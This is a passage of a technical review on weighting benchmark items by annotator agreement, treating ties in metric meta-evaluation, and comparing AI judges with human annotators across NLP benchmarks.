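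This weighted score ranks models in the same order as their unweighted average agreement with individual annotators. Since $\max(s,0)$ equals $(|s|+s)/2$ and $\sum|s|$ is the same for every model, only $\sum s$ affects the order, and $s$ is the share of annotators who agree with the model on a comparison minus the share who disagree. In the example, the first model agrees with 90%, 80% and 40% of annotators on the three comparisons, an average of 70%, and the second averages 50%. Similarly, for labels with two classes and the same number of votes on every item, accuracy weighted by the majority margin ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy against individual annotators.

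Avraham and Goldberg built two Hebrew datasets with 18 to 20 annotators per target word, but they tested only one model, word2vec, so their results give no evidence about model rankings. On the larger dataset, word2vec scored 0.718 with the new measure and had a Spearman correlation of 0.451. These numbers are on different scales, and there is no unweighted score on the same comparisons, so we can't tell what the weights changed.

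Most of the weights in that dataset also don't come from annotators. Besides good candidates, each target word has two distractors and one random word, and every good candidate ranks above all three with $R = 1$ by definition. By the published counts, this applies to 753 of the 1,063 comparisons. Some of these comparisons get full weight because of a design decision about which relation between words should count, such as ranking "musician" above "song" for the target "singer". Word2vec did worst on the comparisons with distractors (0.625).

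When $R$ comes from votes, small panels make its weights too high. If the population is evenly split on a comparison, the right weight is 0, but the average weight is 0.18 with 20 annotators and 0.38 with five.

### Ties

If every annotator considers two items equally good, and we count a tie as half a vote for each, $R$ is 0.5 and the weight is 0, the same as when half the annotators strongly prefer one item and half the other. But when they all call it a tie, the annotators agree completely, and a model that puts one item far above the other is wrong. Because the weight is 0, that mistake doesn't affect the model's score.

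Ties are common. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) report in *Ties Matter* that when experts scored English–German translations, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence were tied, mostly because neither contained an error. Versions of Kendall's tau treat ties differently, but none of the established ones rewards an automatic metric for predicting a tie correctly. They illustrate this with six translations that have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two translations. Another gives scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks all six pairwise ties among the first four. The two metrics get almost the same score on tau-b, the most common version, at 0.78 and 0.77. If correctly predicted ties count as correct, the first metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second gets 9.

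The treatment of ties can decide which metric ranks first. MaTESe, a metric that gives tied scores to about 72% of pairs, came first under tau-b and fourteenth under a version that counts each of its ties as a mistake. It came first partly because tau-b is undefined when all the scores for a sentence are tied, and the standard procedure drops such sentences from the average. That left 773 sentences for MaTESe and 1,133 for a rival, Metric-X. When Deutsch and colleagues compared the two on the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher.

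Weighted correlations have the same problem. If nearly all the weight falls on items with the same reference rating, the weighted variance of the human ranks approaches zero and the correlation becomes unstable or undefined. Weighting by raw inverse variance would cause this in the emoji dataset from the last section.

As a remedy, Deutsch and colleagues propose scoring each metric by the share of pairs it gets right, including ties. Metrics with continuous scores almost never produce exact ties, so the procedure treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen separately for each metric to maximise its accuracy. MaTESe came fourth under this rule. The rule assumes that outputs with the same human score are equally good, which is plausible when experts count errors. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024)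 caution that ties on a coarse scale, such as 1 to 5, may be less reliable, because two answers can both get a 4 when the scale has nothing between 4 and 5. They also ranked 32 metrics with 12 combinations of coefficient and grouping, and found that the choice of combination changed the order even without weights.

### Weighting pairs of systems by confidence

Other methods apply a similar idea to automatic metrics for machine translation, which researchers rank by how well each reproduces the human ranking of a set of translation systems. The metrics correspond to the models in a benchmark, and the translation systems to the items. Some of these systems are so close that their order in the human ranking is largely due to chance, so a metric should not lose much for reversing them.

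Search engines present the same difficulty. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed et al., 2018) examined 11 test collections for search and found that 22% to 37% of system pairs did not differ significantly. The paper proposed a version of Kendall's tau that compares two rankings by each pair's order and the statistical significance of its difference. The score is the average of $1-P$ over all pairs, where $P$ is a pair's penalty.

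| Order of the pair in the two rankings | Rankings in which the difference is significant | Penalty $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both or neither | 0 |
| Same | One | $\alpha$ |
| Reversed | Neither | $\beta$ |
| Reversed | One | $\alpha+\beta$ |
| Reversed | Both | 2 |

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, the new measure is the ordinary tau. Kutlu and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which penalizes swapping two indistinguishable systems less than failing to detect a real difference. Suppose three systems differ significantly in the full evaluation, and a cheaper evaluation puts them in the same order but finds no significant differences. The ordinary tau is then 1, while the new measure with these settings is 0.

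The new measure can reverse a conclusion drawn from the ordinary tau. Kutlu and colleagues compared two cheap ways to rank 30 search systems, one based on a sample of the official relevance judgements and the other on crowdworkers' judgements of the same documents. The crowdworkers' ranking was closer to the full official one by the ordinary tau (0.937 against 0.905) but further from it by the new measure (0.854 against 0.873). Kutlu and colleagues consider the second result correct, because crowdworkers sometimes disagree with the official judgements that define the full ranking. That is reasonable, but the comparison used a single collection. The new measure also varies widely with the penalty settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from 0.744 to 0.996 for two rankings of 127 systems with an ordinary tau of 0.90.

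Soft pairwise accuracy avoids both the penalties and the significance threshold. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, define it as

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of translation systems and $p_{ij}$ is a p-value for the hypothesis that system $i$ is better than system $j$, based on human scores ($h$) or the metric's scores ($m$). To compute it, they randomly swap the two systems' scores on each sentence many times, and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence for system $i$, a value near 1 is strong evidence for system $j$, and 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable. Ordinary pairwise accuracy only asks whether both values are on the same side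 of 0.5, and gives the same order of metrics as Kendall's tau.

| Human p-value | Metric's p-value | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agreement weight like Avraham and Goldberg's would nearly ignore the third and fourth rows, where the human ranking is uncertain. Soft pairwise accuracy gives those pairs full weight and rewards a metric whose ranking is also uncertain. A metric that confidently ranks one of two equally good systems above the other therefore loses credit, even if that system is the nominal winner.

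The uncertainty in the p-values also has a different source, which is how the two systems' scores vary from sentence to sentence, so the method works even with one annotator per sentence. Annotator noise affects the p-values only by making the scores vary more. With enough sentences, almost any real difference between the systems becomes certain, whereas annotators can remain divided on an item however many of them vote.

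Thompson and colleagues tested the measure on six sets of human scores from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. On one set, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, while the soft version gave each one a different score. The soft version also produced 31% more significant differences between metrics on average, and its ranking of the metrics changed less when the researchers removed translation systems. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so these results don't show that the new ranking is more accurate.

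WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared it with ordinary pairwise accuracy on dozens of metrics. No metric's score differed by more than 0.033 between the two, and the order was nearly the same, but taking confidence into account separated the metrics into 20 significance groups instead of 10. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* also uses soft pairwise accuracy for its 2026 competition. WMT (2026) announced that its latest task would again compare metrics at the level of whole systems, but its task description did not name the measure.

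In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) propose an alternative measure, which estimates how much human work a metric can save when researchers combine its scores with a smaller number of human ones. For each pair of systems, they correlate the human and automatic score differences across sentences, square the correlation and average over pairs. A value of 0.4 means that about 40% fewer human-scored sentences give the same precision. They report that this measure separates metrics better and ranks them more stably than soft pairwise accuracy. But squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation can score well. This is a problem only when the metric has to replace human scores, because otherwise the human scores correct it.

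### How strong the weights should be

None of these formulas says how much less a contested item should count. For a simple average, a short derivation gives an answer. Suppose that annotators rate two chatbots' answers to each question, and let $D_i$ be the difference between the two mean ratings on question $i$. Write

$$D_i = \Delta + u_i + e_i,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average gap between the models, $u_i$ is how far the true gap on this question departs from the average, and $e_i$ is annotator noise. Let $u_i$ have variance $\tau^2$ (the usual symbol, unrelated to Kendall's tau) and $e_i$ variance $v_i$. If all these terms are independent, the weighted average of the differences has variance

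$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2(\tau^2+v_i)}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never below $1/\sum_i \frac{1}{\tau^2+v_i}$, and it reaches that minimum when

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2+v_i}.$$

Weighting by $1/v_i$ leaves out $\tau^2$, the variance of the true gap from item to item. Even with perfect ratings, one item measures the gap only on that item, and the gap on the next may be quite different, which limits how much any single item should count. If $\tau^2 = 1$ and two items have noise variances of 0.1 and 0.5, the best weights are 1/1.1 and 1/1.5, which differ by a factor of 1.36. Weighting by $1/v_i$ would make them differ by a factor of 5.

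Using the larger factor is worse than not weighting at all. Suppose that half of $n$ items have each noise level.

| Weight of a quiet item relative to a noisy one | Variance of the average when $\tau^2 = 1$ | Variance when $\tau^2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | $1.30/n$ | $0.40/n$ |
| Best ratio (1.36 and 3, respectively) | $1.27/n$ | $0.30/n$ |
| 5 (inverse noise variance) | $1.61/n$ | $0.31/n$ |

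When real differences between items dominate, the best weights reduce the variance by only 2%, and weighting by inverse noise variance increases it by 24%. Weighting helps when annotator noise is large compared with those differences, as in the last column. To find out which case applies, one can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance of the $D_i$, as Cumlin does for mean ratings. If the two answers' errors are independent, the noise variance of $D_i$ is the sum of the noise variances of the two mean ratings.

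The derivation assumes that the real variation between items is unrelated to the noise. If the gap between the models depends on how contested an item is, the weighted average estimates a different quantity. Suppose model A is truly better by 1.0 on the quiet half of the items and model B by 1.2 on the noisy half. B is better by 0.1 on average, but weighting the halves by 1.36 and 1 puts A ahead by 0.07. More items or annotators would not correct this, because it is bias rather than random error.

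The best weights also depend on which models are being compared, since $\tau^2$ is larger for two models with very different strengths than for two versions of the same model. A leaderboard needs a single set of weights for all its models, which is another reason to keep the differences between weights small. For correlations, the best weights also depend on how differently the two models score each item.

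Accuracy needs a different formula because a wrong label reverses the sign of the true difference instead of adding noise around it. With two classes, an item on which the models disagree always favours one of them by exactly one point, whether or not its label is reliable. If the models are close, all such items are therefore about equally noisy. The expected gap varies between items because it is the true gap multiplied by the factor $2q_i-1$ described earlier, where $q_i$ is the probability that the reference label is right. If the true gap and the models' rate of disagreement are the same on all items, the weights most likely to identify the better model are proportional to $2q_i-1$.

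For label accuracies of 95% and 70%, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.4. If half the items are of each kind, these weights improve the comparison by as much as adding 15% more items would, even though the effective number of items falls by 13%. The best weights depend on the probability that the label is right, and agreement is only a proxy for that. When annotators split evenly over a matter of taste, neither label is wrong, but weighting by the majority margin would give the item almost no weight.

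## Testing whether the weighted ranking is more accurate

When weighting reverses the order of two models, the scores alone cannot show which order is right. Both rankings need to be compared with judgements that were used in neither, preferably from a much larger group of annotators or from experts. A good test also has to rule out two other explanations for an improvement. Uneven weights can reverse the order of two models with close scores by chance, and weights that favour the ends of the rating scale can change a ranking even if agreement is irrelevant.

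### How to run the test

The test needs a dataset with many annotators per item and several models' scores on it. SimLex-999 would work, because it has at least 36 ratings for each word pair. For each word pair, five randomly drawn annotators provide the agreement weight, another five provide the reference rating, and the rest serve as the criterion. The mean of five ratings has a reliability of about 0.91 on this dataset, which leaves some random error for the weights to reduce, whereas the mean of the full panel has almost none. The test ranks the models with and without the weights, using the same reference ratings, and counts how many pairs of models each ranking puts in the same order as the criterion group does. It repeats this with several hundred random draws, because the result of a single draw may be due to chance.

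The weights should come from different annotators than the reference labels, because a panel's agreement can be related to the error in its mean. Suppose 80% of people would rate an item 1 and 20% would rate it 5, so that its true mean is 1.8. About a third of five-person panels will all give it a 1. Their mean is 0.8 too low, yet the item gets full weight because they agreed. With two-class labels, this relation can help instead. On an item that divides the population 70–30, a unanimous panel of five has chosen the more popular label 99% of the time, compared with 70% for a panel that splits 3–2. It is therefore useful to run the test with both separate and shared annotators. If weighting helps only when the same annotators supply the weights and the reference labels, the benefit comes from chance errors in that panel rather than lasting differences between items.

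The next test is to shuffle the weights among the items, which keeps the effective number of items the same but breaks the link with agreement. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, model B led by 0.8 points on plain accuracy, and model A led by 0.4 points with weights. If exactly one of the two models is right on 200 of the items, B would lead by 0.8 points on average with shuffled weights, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and A would lead by 0.4 points or more in only about 0.3% of shuffles. Uneven weights alone are therefore unlikely to explain the reversal. The same shuffles can test whether the reversal is an improvement, by showing whether the real weights bring the ranking closer to the criterion than most shuffled weights do.

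For ratings, agreement tends to be higher near the ends of the scale, as explained in the section on weights, so weighting by agreement also tends to emphasize items there. Sorting the items into bands by mean rating and shuffling the weights only within each band separates this emphasis from the effect of agreement itself, because each band keeps its share of the total weight. If the shuffled weights bring the ranking as close to the criterion as the original weights do, the benefit comes from emphasizing certain parts of the scale.

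The last step is to resample the items with replacement, keeping the models' answers to each item together, to get an interval for each gap. If contested items are as common among the 200 items as in the whole benchmark, the example's results are roughly as follows.

| | Estimate in A's favour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in plain accuracy | −0.8 points | −3.6 to 2.0 |
| Gap in weighted accuracy | 0.4 points | −2.5 to 3.3 |
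| Change due to weighting | 1.2 points | 0.3 to 2.0 |

We can be fairly sure that weighting helps A, because both scores share most of the sampling error, which cancels out when we compare them. But neither score shows which model is better.

The intervals should also reflect the choice of annotators, which requires resampling the annotators too. Drawing them with replacement produces duplicates, which always agree with each other. With five annotators, any two draws are the same person 20% of the time, so an item on which 60% of pairs agree would appear to have 68% agreement. The simplest solution is to compute the weights only from pairs of different people.

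A test on one leaderboard will rarely be conclusive. For example, six models form only 15 pairs, and weighting may reverse just one or two of them. Even if weighting reversed five pairs, the criterion would support all five reversals by chance about 3% of the time if the pairs were independent, and more often in practice because the pairs share models. Testing more models and benchmarks solves this problem, but drawing more random samples of annotators doesn't.

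A large pool's unweighted ranking is the right criterion if the aim is to use a few annotators to predict what a large pool would conclude about all the items. Some leaderboard maintainers may instead believe that contested items should count less however many people judge them. Their weighted ranking measures something else, so they need a different criterion, such as expert judgement or the choices of the people who will use the models. Applying the same weights to the large pool's ratings would bias the test towards the weighted ranking, because both rankings would then count contested items less.

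### Higher correlations and more stable rankings

Weighting often raises every model's correlation with the human ratings, but this doesn't show that the ranking is more accurate, because removing random error can raise every score by the same factor without improving the order. For example, in *Rethinking Crowd Sourcing for Semantic Similarity*, Solomon, Cohn and colleagues (2021) had three annotators rate the similarity of each of about 35,000 sentence pairs from 1 to 5, then tried five rules for removing unreliable annotators. The most effective combination removed people who gave nearly everything the same rating and people who rated random pairs as more similar than related ones. It had the following effect on six automatic measures of similarity.

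| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 10.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.60 | 0.67 | 10.7% |
| Shared words | 0.59 | 0.65 | 10.8% |
| L2 distance | 0.56 | 0.62 | 10.2% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 10.4% |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.50 | 0.55 | 9.9% |

The order did not change. The increases are almost equal, as they would be if the filters' only effect had been to raise the reliability of the ratings by about 22%.

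Solomon and colleagues filtered annotators rather than items, so their results are only indirect evidence about agreement weighting. Their one rule based on agreement removed annotators who contradicted the other two in more than half of the cases where those two agreed. It changed no correlation by more than 0.05%. Two other rules lowered every correlation. Removing slow annotators lowered them by 3–4%, and removing annotators who were inconsistent about whether sentiment affects similarity lowered them by 9–11%.

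The choice of annotators can have a much larger effect than any of these filters. ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of people who gave a 1 or a 5 more than half the time, but at only 0.28 with those of people who mostly gave a 2 or a 4. Solomon and colleagues suggest that treating similarity as a yes-or-no question might give clearer results. They also suggest that the automatic measures may miss finer distinctions that some people see. If so, choosing the annotators who agree best with the measures would hide the problem.

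Stability doesn't prove that a ranking is accurate either. A ranking that hardly changes when we redraw the annotators has little random error, but it may have a large systematic error. In the earlier example of two chatbots, B was better by 0.1 overall, although A was better on the quiet half of the items. If each quiet item counts five times as much as a noisy one, A wrongly leads by 0.63. This weighted ranking is more stable than the unweighted one because it depends mainly on items where the ratings barely vary, so nearly every new panel of annotators will also put A ahead.

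### Which annotators to use as the criterion

The result of the test can depend on whose ratings serve as the criterion. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had language models of different sizes rate the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, the scores from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.55 with the experts' mean ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

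The crowdworkers' ratings were fairly consistent with one another. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with the mean of the other four, and the reliability of the mean coherence rating was slightly higher for the crowdworkers (0.83) than for the experts (0.79). But the crowdworkers' ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on the system that wrote the summary. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. If these crowdworkers' ratings were used to judge accuracy, the choice between a weighted and an unweighted ranking of the 16 systems would be close to random, even though the usual reliability coefficients look fine.

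Before using a panel as the criterion for ranking text-writing models, researchers need to check how much of the variance in its ratings depends on which model wrote the text. This check isn't sufficient, because a panel could distinguish the models by something irrelevant, such as length. Narayanan claims only that the two panels aren't interchangeable, not that the experts were right. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, rated the summaries a second time after seeing one another's scores, so the difference may come from the procedure as well as the people.

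Few datasets allow even this comparison. Narayanan checked 13 resources for validating AI judges, and only SummEval had several systems to compare and separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups. ChaosNLI, a collection of language inference items, includes how many annotators chose each label but not who they were. We could still draw small panels from those counts, but not resample annotators across items. MultiPref has both crowdworkers and experts, but only two of each per pair of responses.

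### Comparing results on agreed and contested items

Some researchers group items by annotator agreement and score each group separately, instead of weighting the items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Correlation* (2024) for several datasets, including MNLI, a language inference benchmark with five human labels per item. They collected 20 labels per item from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared its majority label with the human majority label. The results for "matched", one of MNLI's two test sets, are below.

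| Items | Share of items | Alpha between humans | Alpha between human and machine majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the model seems to match the human majority as well as people match one another. It falls well short of people on unanimous items but seems much better than them on contested ones. Two other language models showed the same pattern. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the apparent equality is largely an illusion created by noisy labels, and recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement.

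The human column, however, follows almost entirely from how the items were chosen. On unanimous items, alpha is 1.00 by definition. If the three labels are about equally common, two annotators agree by chance a third of the time. A 4–1 split always has 60% agreeing pairs, so alpha on those items must be about

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.40,$$

whoever the annotators are, and a 3–2 split gives about 0.10. A sixth annotator would not match the other five on every unanimous item, so 1.00 is too high a standard for the model. The low human figures on contested items are just as artificial. Elangovan and colleagues' own simulation illustrates this with a program that labels items at random. With two classes, it must match one of two annotators who disagree, so on those items it agrees with people half the time, while they never agree with each other.

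In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three software benchmarks to measure how much of the pattern remains with a fairer human baseline. They used the published scores of the best AI judge from each original study.

| Benchmark | Items | Annotators per item | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, which describe a change to a program | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
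| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

The usual comparison favours the judge because it compares the judge with the median of all the annotators, but compares the annotators with one another. He et al. instead held out each annotator in turn and compared that person with the median of the rest. The commit messages were rated on how well they explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages whose ratings varied most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median. Individual annotators had an alpha of only 0.40 with one another but 0.57 with the median of the others, and the difference between 0.57 and 0.63 was not statistically significant.

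This baseline doesn't remove the effect of selection, because the ratings used for evaluation still determine which items count as contested. For the commit messages, He and colleagues therefore used three annotators to sort the items and the other three to evaluate GPT-4, and averaged the results over all 20 ways to divide the six. GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

The code summaries had too few annotators for this, so He and colleagues tested a human annotator in the judge's role instead. On the summaries whose adequacy was most contested, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 in both of the benchmark's programming languages, Java and Python. When they selected contested summaries by how much two annotators disagreed, the third annotator beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On those same summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Any judge whose ratings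 aren't used to select the summaries gets this advantage, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence that it judges contested items better than people do.

The models still mostly fall short on agreed items when the comparison is a held-out annotator rather than perfect agreement. On commit messages that five annotators rated unanimously, the sixth annotator's alpha with them was 0.93 for how well a message described the change and 0.76 for how well it explained the reason. Both are below 1.00, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. For readability, a similar check halved Mistral Large's shortfall on agreed items to 0.13, which was no longer significant. Over all items, the judges scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion in all three benchmarks, though not significantly for readability. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do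 better than the original judges.

Agreement weights would distort a comparison between models and people in the same way, because they give the most weight to items on which the annotators happened to agree. This problem affects a ranking of models less, since none of the models helped choose the items. Neither study tests whether a weighted ranking would be more accurate, and Elangovan and colleagues say that their experiments are not meant to rank the models.

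### Trials that compare several models

Three studies report weighted scores for several models. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) weights sentences by how clearly they express a medical relation. *A Perceptually Weighted Rank Correlation Indicator for Objective Image Quality Assessment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) weights pairs of images. The third study, by He and colleagues, proposes an agreement-weighted score for AI judges. The table shows the number of reversals, calculated from the published scores and excluding ties.

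| Study | What gets a weight | Comparisons between models | Reversals | Outside criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumitrache and colleagues | Sentences | 14 | 0 | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Pairs of images | 657 | 20 | None, only the same ratings |
| He and colleagues | Summaries, messages and code snippets | 135 | 14 | None |

Dumitrache and colleagues asked 15 crowdworkers per sentence which of 12 relations, such as "treats" or "causes", held between two medical terms. If $n_r$ is the number of votes for relation $r$, the sentence's score for that relation is

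$$s_r = \frac{n_r}{\sqrt{\sum_c n_c^2}},$$

where the sum also includes votes for "other" and "none". A sentence with 10 votes for "causes", 2 for one other relation and 1 each for three more scores 0.97 for "causes". In the evaluation, a sentence whose reference label is positive gets the weight $s_r$, and one whose label is negative gets $1-s_r$. These weights go into F1, a standard measure that combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives that it finds.

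The "models" were versions of a single classifier trained on labels from the crowd, from medical experts, from a single crowdworker or from an automatic method. Weighting raised every F1 score but left the order unchanged. (One published figure, a weighted score of 0.658 for the single-crowdworker version on "causes", would imply a reversal. It appears to be a misprint, because the precision and recall in the same row give 0.51.)

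Weighting did widen some gaps. On "causes", the crowd-trained version's lead over the expert-trained one grew from 0.004 to 0.029. But its training labels and the weights came from the same crowd votes, so the weights may favour it. Dumitrache and colleagues also removed 47 sentences whose correct label they could not settle, which reduced the amount of disagreement in the trial.

Wu and colleagues compared up to 13 programs that predict how people rate the quality of images. They used five databases and, for the programs that need training, three different amounts of training data. In their version of Kendall's tau, a pair of images with mean ratings $x_i$ and $x_j$, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, counts in proportion to

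$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.175(|x_i-x_j|-T)}},$$

where $T$ is the difference that people are assumed to need before they notice it. If $T$ is 8, this factor is 0.26 for images 2 points apart and 0.89 for images 20 points apart. Another factor gives more weight to high-quality images and to large errors in rank. The final score combines the results for a range of values of $T$, which Wu and colleagues set from the smallest and largest standard deviations of the ratings in each database.

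This is only loosely agreement weighting. Disagreement affects the range of $T$ for a whole database, but two pairs with the same difference in mean rating get the same factor even if annotators agreed about one and disagreed about the other. All 20 reversals relative to Spearman's correlation involved programs whose Spearman correlations were within 0.03 of each other.

Wu and colleagues checked their weighted score against a second measure, the average difference in human ratings between the images that a program ranks highest and the rest. The second measure agreed with the weighted score in all 20 reversals. But both use the same mean ratings, and both are higher for programs that put high-quality images at the top. The result shows that the weighted score is better at finding such programs, which was its purpose, but not that it corrects for annotator noise.

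He and colleagues' score comes closest to the weighting discussed here. The weight of item $i$ is

$$w_i = \max(0,\; D_i - C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the average distance between two annotators' ratings and $D_i$ is the average distance between the annotators and a scorer that picks ratings at random, according to how common each rating is in the benchmark. The final score is the judge's weighted improvement over random scoring, as a share of the improvement that a typical annotator achieves. If all five ratings on a 1–5 scale are equally common, three annotators who rate an item 5, 5 and 5 give it a weight of 2.0. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give it 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give it zero. On the commit messages, the most contested half of the items for the "reason" criterion kept only 17% of the weight.

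These weights depend on where the ratings fall on the scale as well as on agreement. Three ratings of 3 would give an item a weight of 1.2, while three ratings of 5 would give it 2.0, although the annotators agreed perfectly in both cases. The score therefore has neither of the protections described above. It does not control for position on the scale, and it uses the same annotators' ratings for both the weights and the reference.

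The 14 reversals come from comparing how the weighted score and alpha against the median rating rank six judges on nine criteria. On how well a commit message describes the change, for example, GPT-4 rises from fifth to third place, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. None of the reversed pairs has clearly separate confidence intervals on the weighted score. The weights are also not the only difference between the two scores, because the weighted score measures distances to individual ratings, while alpha measures agreement with their median. Isolating the effect of the weights would require recomputing He and colleagues' score with equal weights and comparing both versions with ratings from new annotators.

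## Where agreement misleads about reliability

Agreement weights rest on an assumption that none of these trials tested: that a reference label is more trustworthy when annotators agree on it. This is often true, since careless mistakes cause disagreement and also make the label worse. But annotators can agree on a wrong answer or split between several right ones, and how much they agree depends on what they compare and who they are. (Small panels and the ends of rating scales distort agreement too, as described earlier.)

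### Shared mistakes

Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if the original document supports everything in it, so annotators should reject a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead go by their overall impression and accept a summary if most of it is supported.

The four benchmarks had one human label per summary and none for individual sentences, so five language models judged each sentence. Each model's verdicts on a summary were then combined in two ways. The minimum is 0 if any sentence fails, as the strict rule requires, while the mean gives partial credit. Labels from annotators who follow the strict rule should correlate better with the minimum, provided that the models don't misjudge too many sentences. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models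 on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. For the most accurate model on HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the correlations were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or at least one sentence each. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. In a sample of these summaries, they checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and found 61 unfaithful. The 40% figure is doubtful because over half the sentences they sampled from that benchmark were fragments or otherwise too unclear to judge. Some of the errors in HaluEval are stray website text in reference summaries from news sites, which may reflect how the benchmark was built more than how people judge.

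Agreement between annotators would not reveal such a bias. Suppose 80% of annotators would accept a summary with one wrong sentence. The majority of five annotators then gives the wrong label 94% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel does so even more often. If all five agree, they are almost certainly wrong. The expected share of agreeing pairs is 0.68, and it rises to about 0.9 if 95% of annotators make the mistake. Weighting by agreement therefore gives the item more weight as the error becomes more common. This can distort a ranking of programs that check summaries. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a program can come first by averaging over sentences as the annotators do, even if a stricter program follows the definition better.

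*JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to check labels that people and AI systems produce together, describes shared bias as a reduction in the number of independent judgements. For ratings, a standard formula gives the size of the reduction. If the errors of any two annotators on an item have a correlation of $r$, then $m$ annotators provide as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five annotators are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two.

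Experts can detect mistakes that annotators share by applying the benchmark's definition step by step to a random sample of unanimous items. For summaries, they would check each sentence separately. If the experts overturn many of the labels, agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. An audit of only contested items would miss these shared mistakes.

### More than one valid answer

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated mistakes from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators to explain their labels and judge them again later. Four annotators labelled 500 language inference items, with one or more labels per item and a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the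 annotators who gave it endorsed their own reason for it.

| Labels counted | Distinct labels on the 500 items | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an annotator who gave them still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 14.7% of the labels were errors. Removing them raised agreement, but much of the disagreement remained. Items kept an average of 1.50 labels out of a possible three, so at least a quarter of them kept two or more. One item that kept both entailment and neutral after the second round pairs "The tree-lined avenue extends less than three blocks to the sea" with "The sea isn't even three blocks away". Some annotators chose entailment because the avenue reaches the sea in under three blocks. One also chose neutral because the speaker's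 location is unclear.

These shares don't apply to language inference in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The error rate also depends on who judges the labels, and 27% fail if the other annotators decide rather than the annotator who gave the label. One item pairs the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had called this a contradiction later rejected that label, but two of the other three accepted it.

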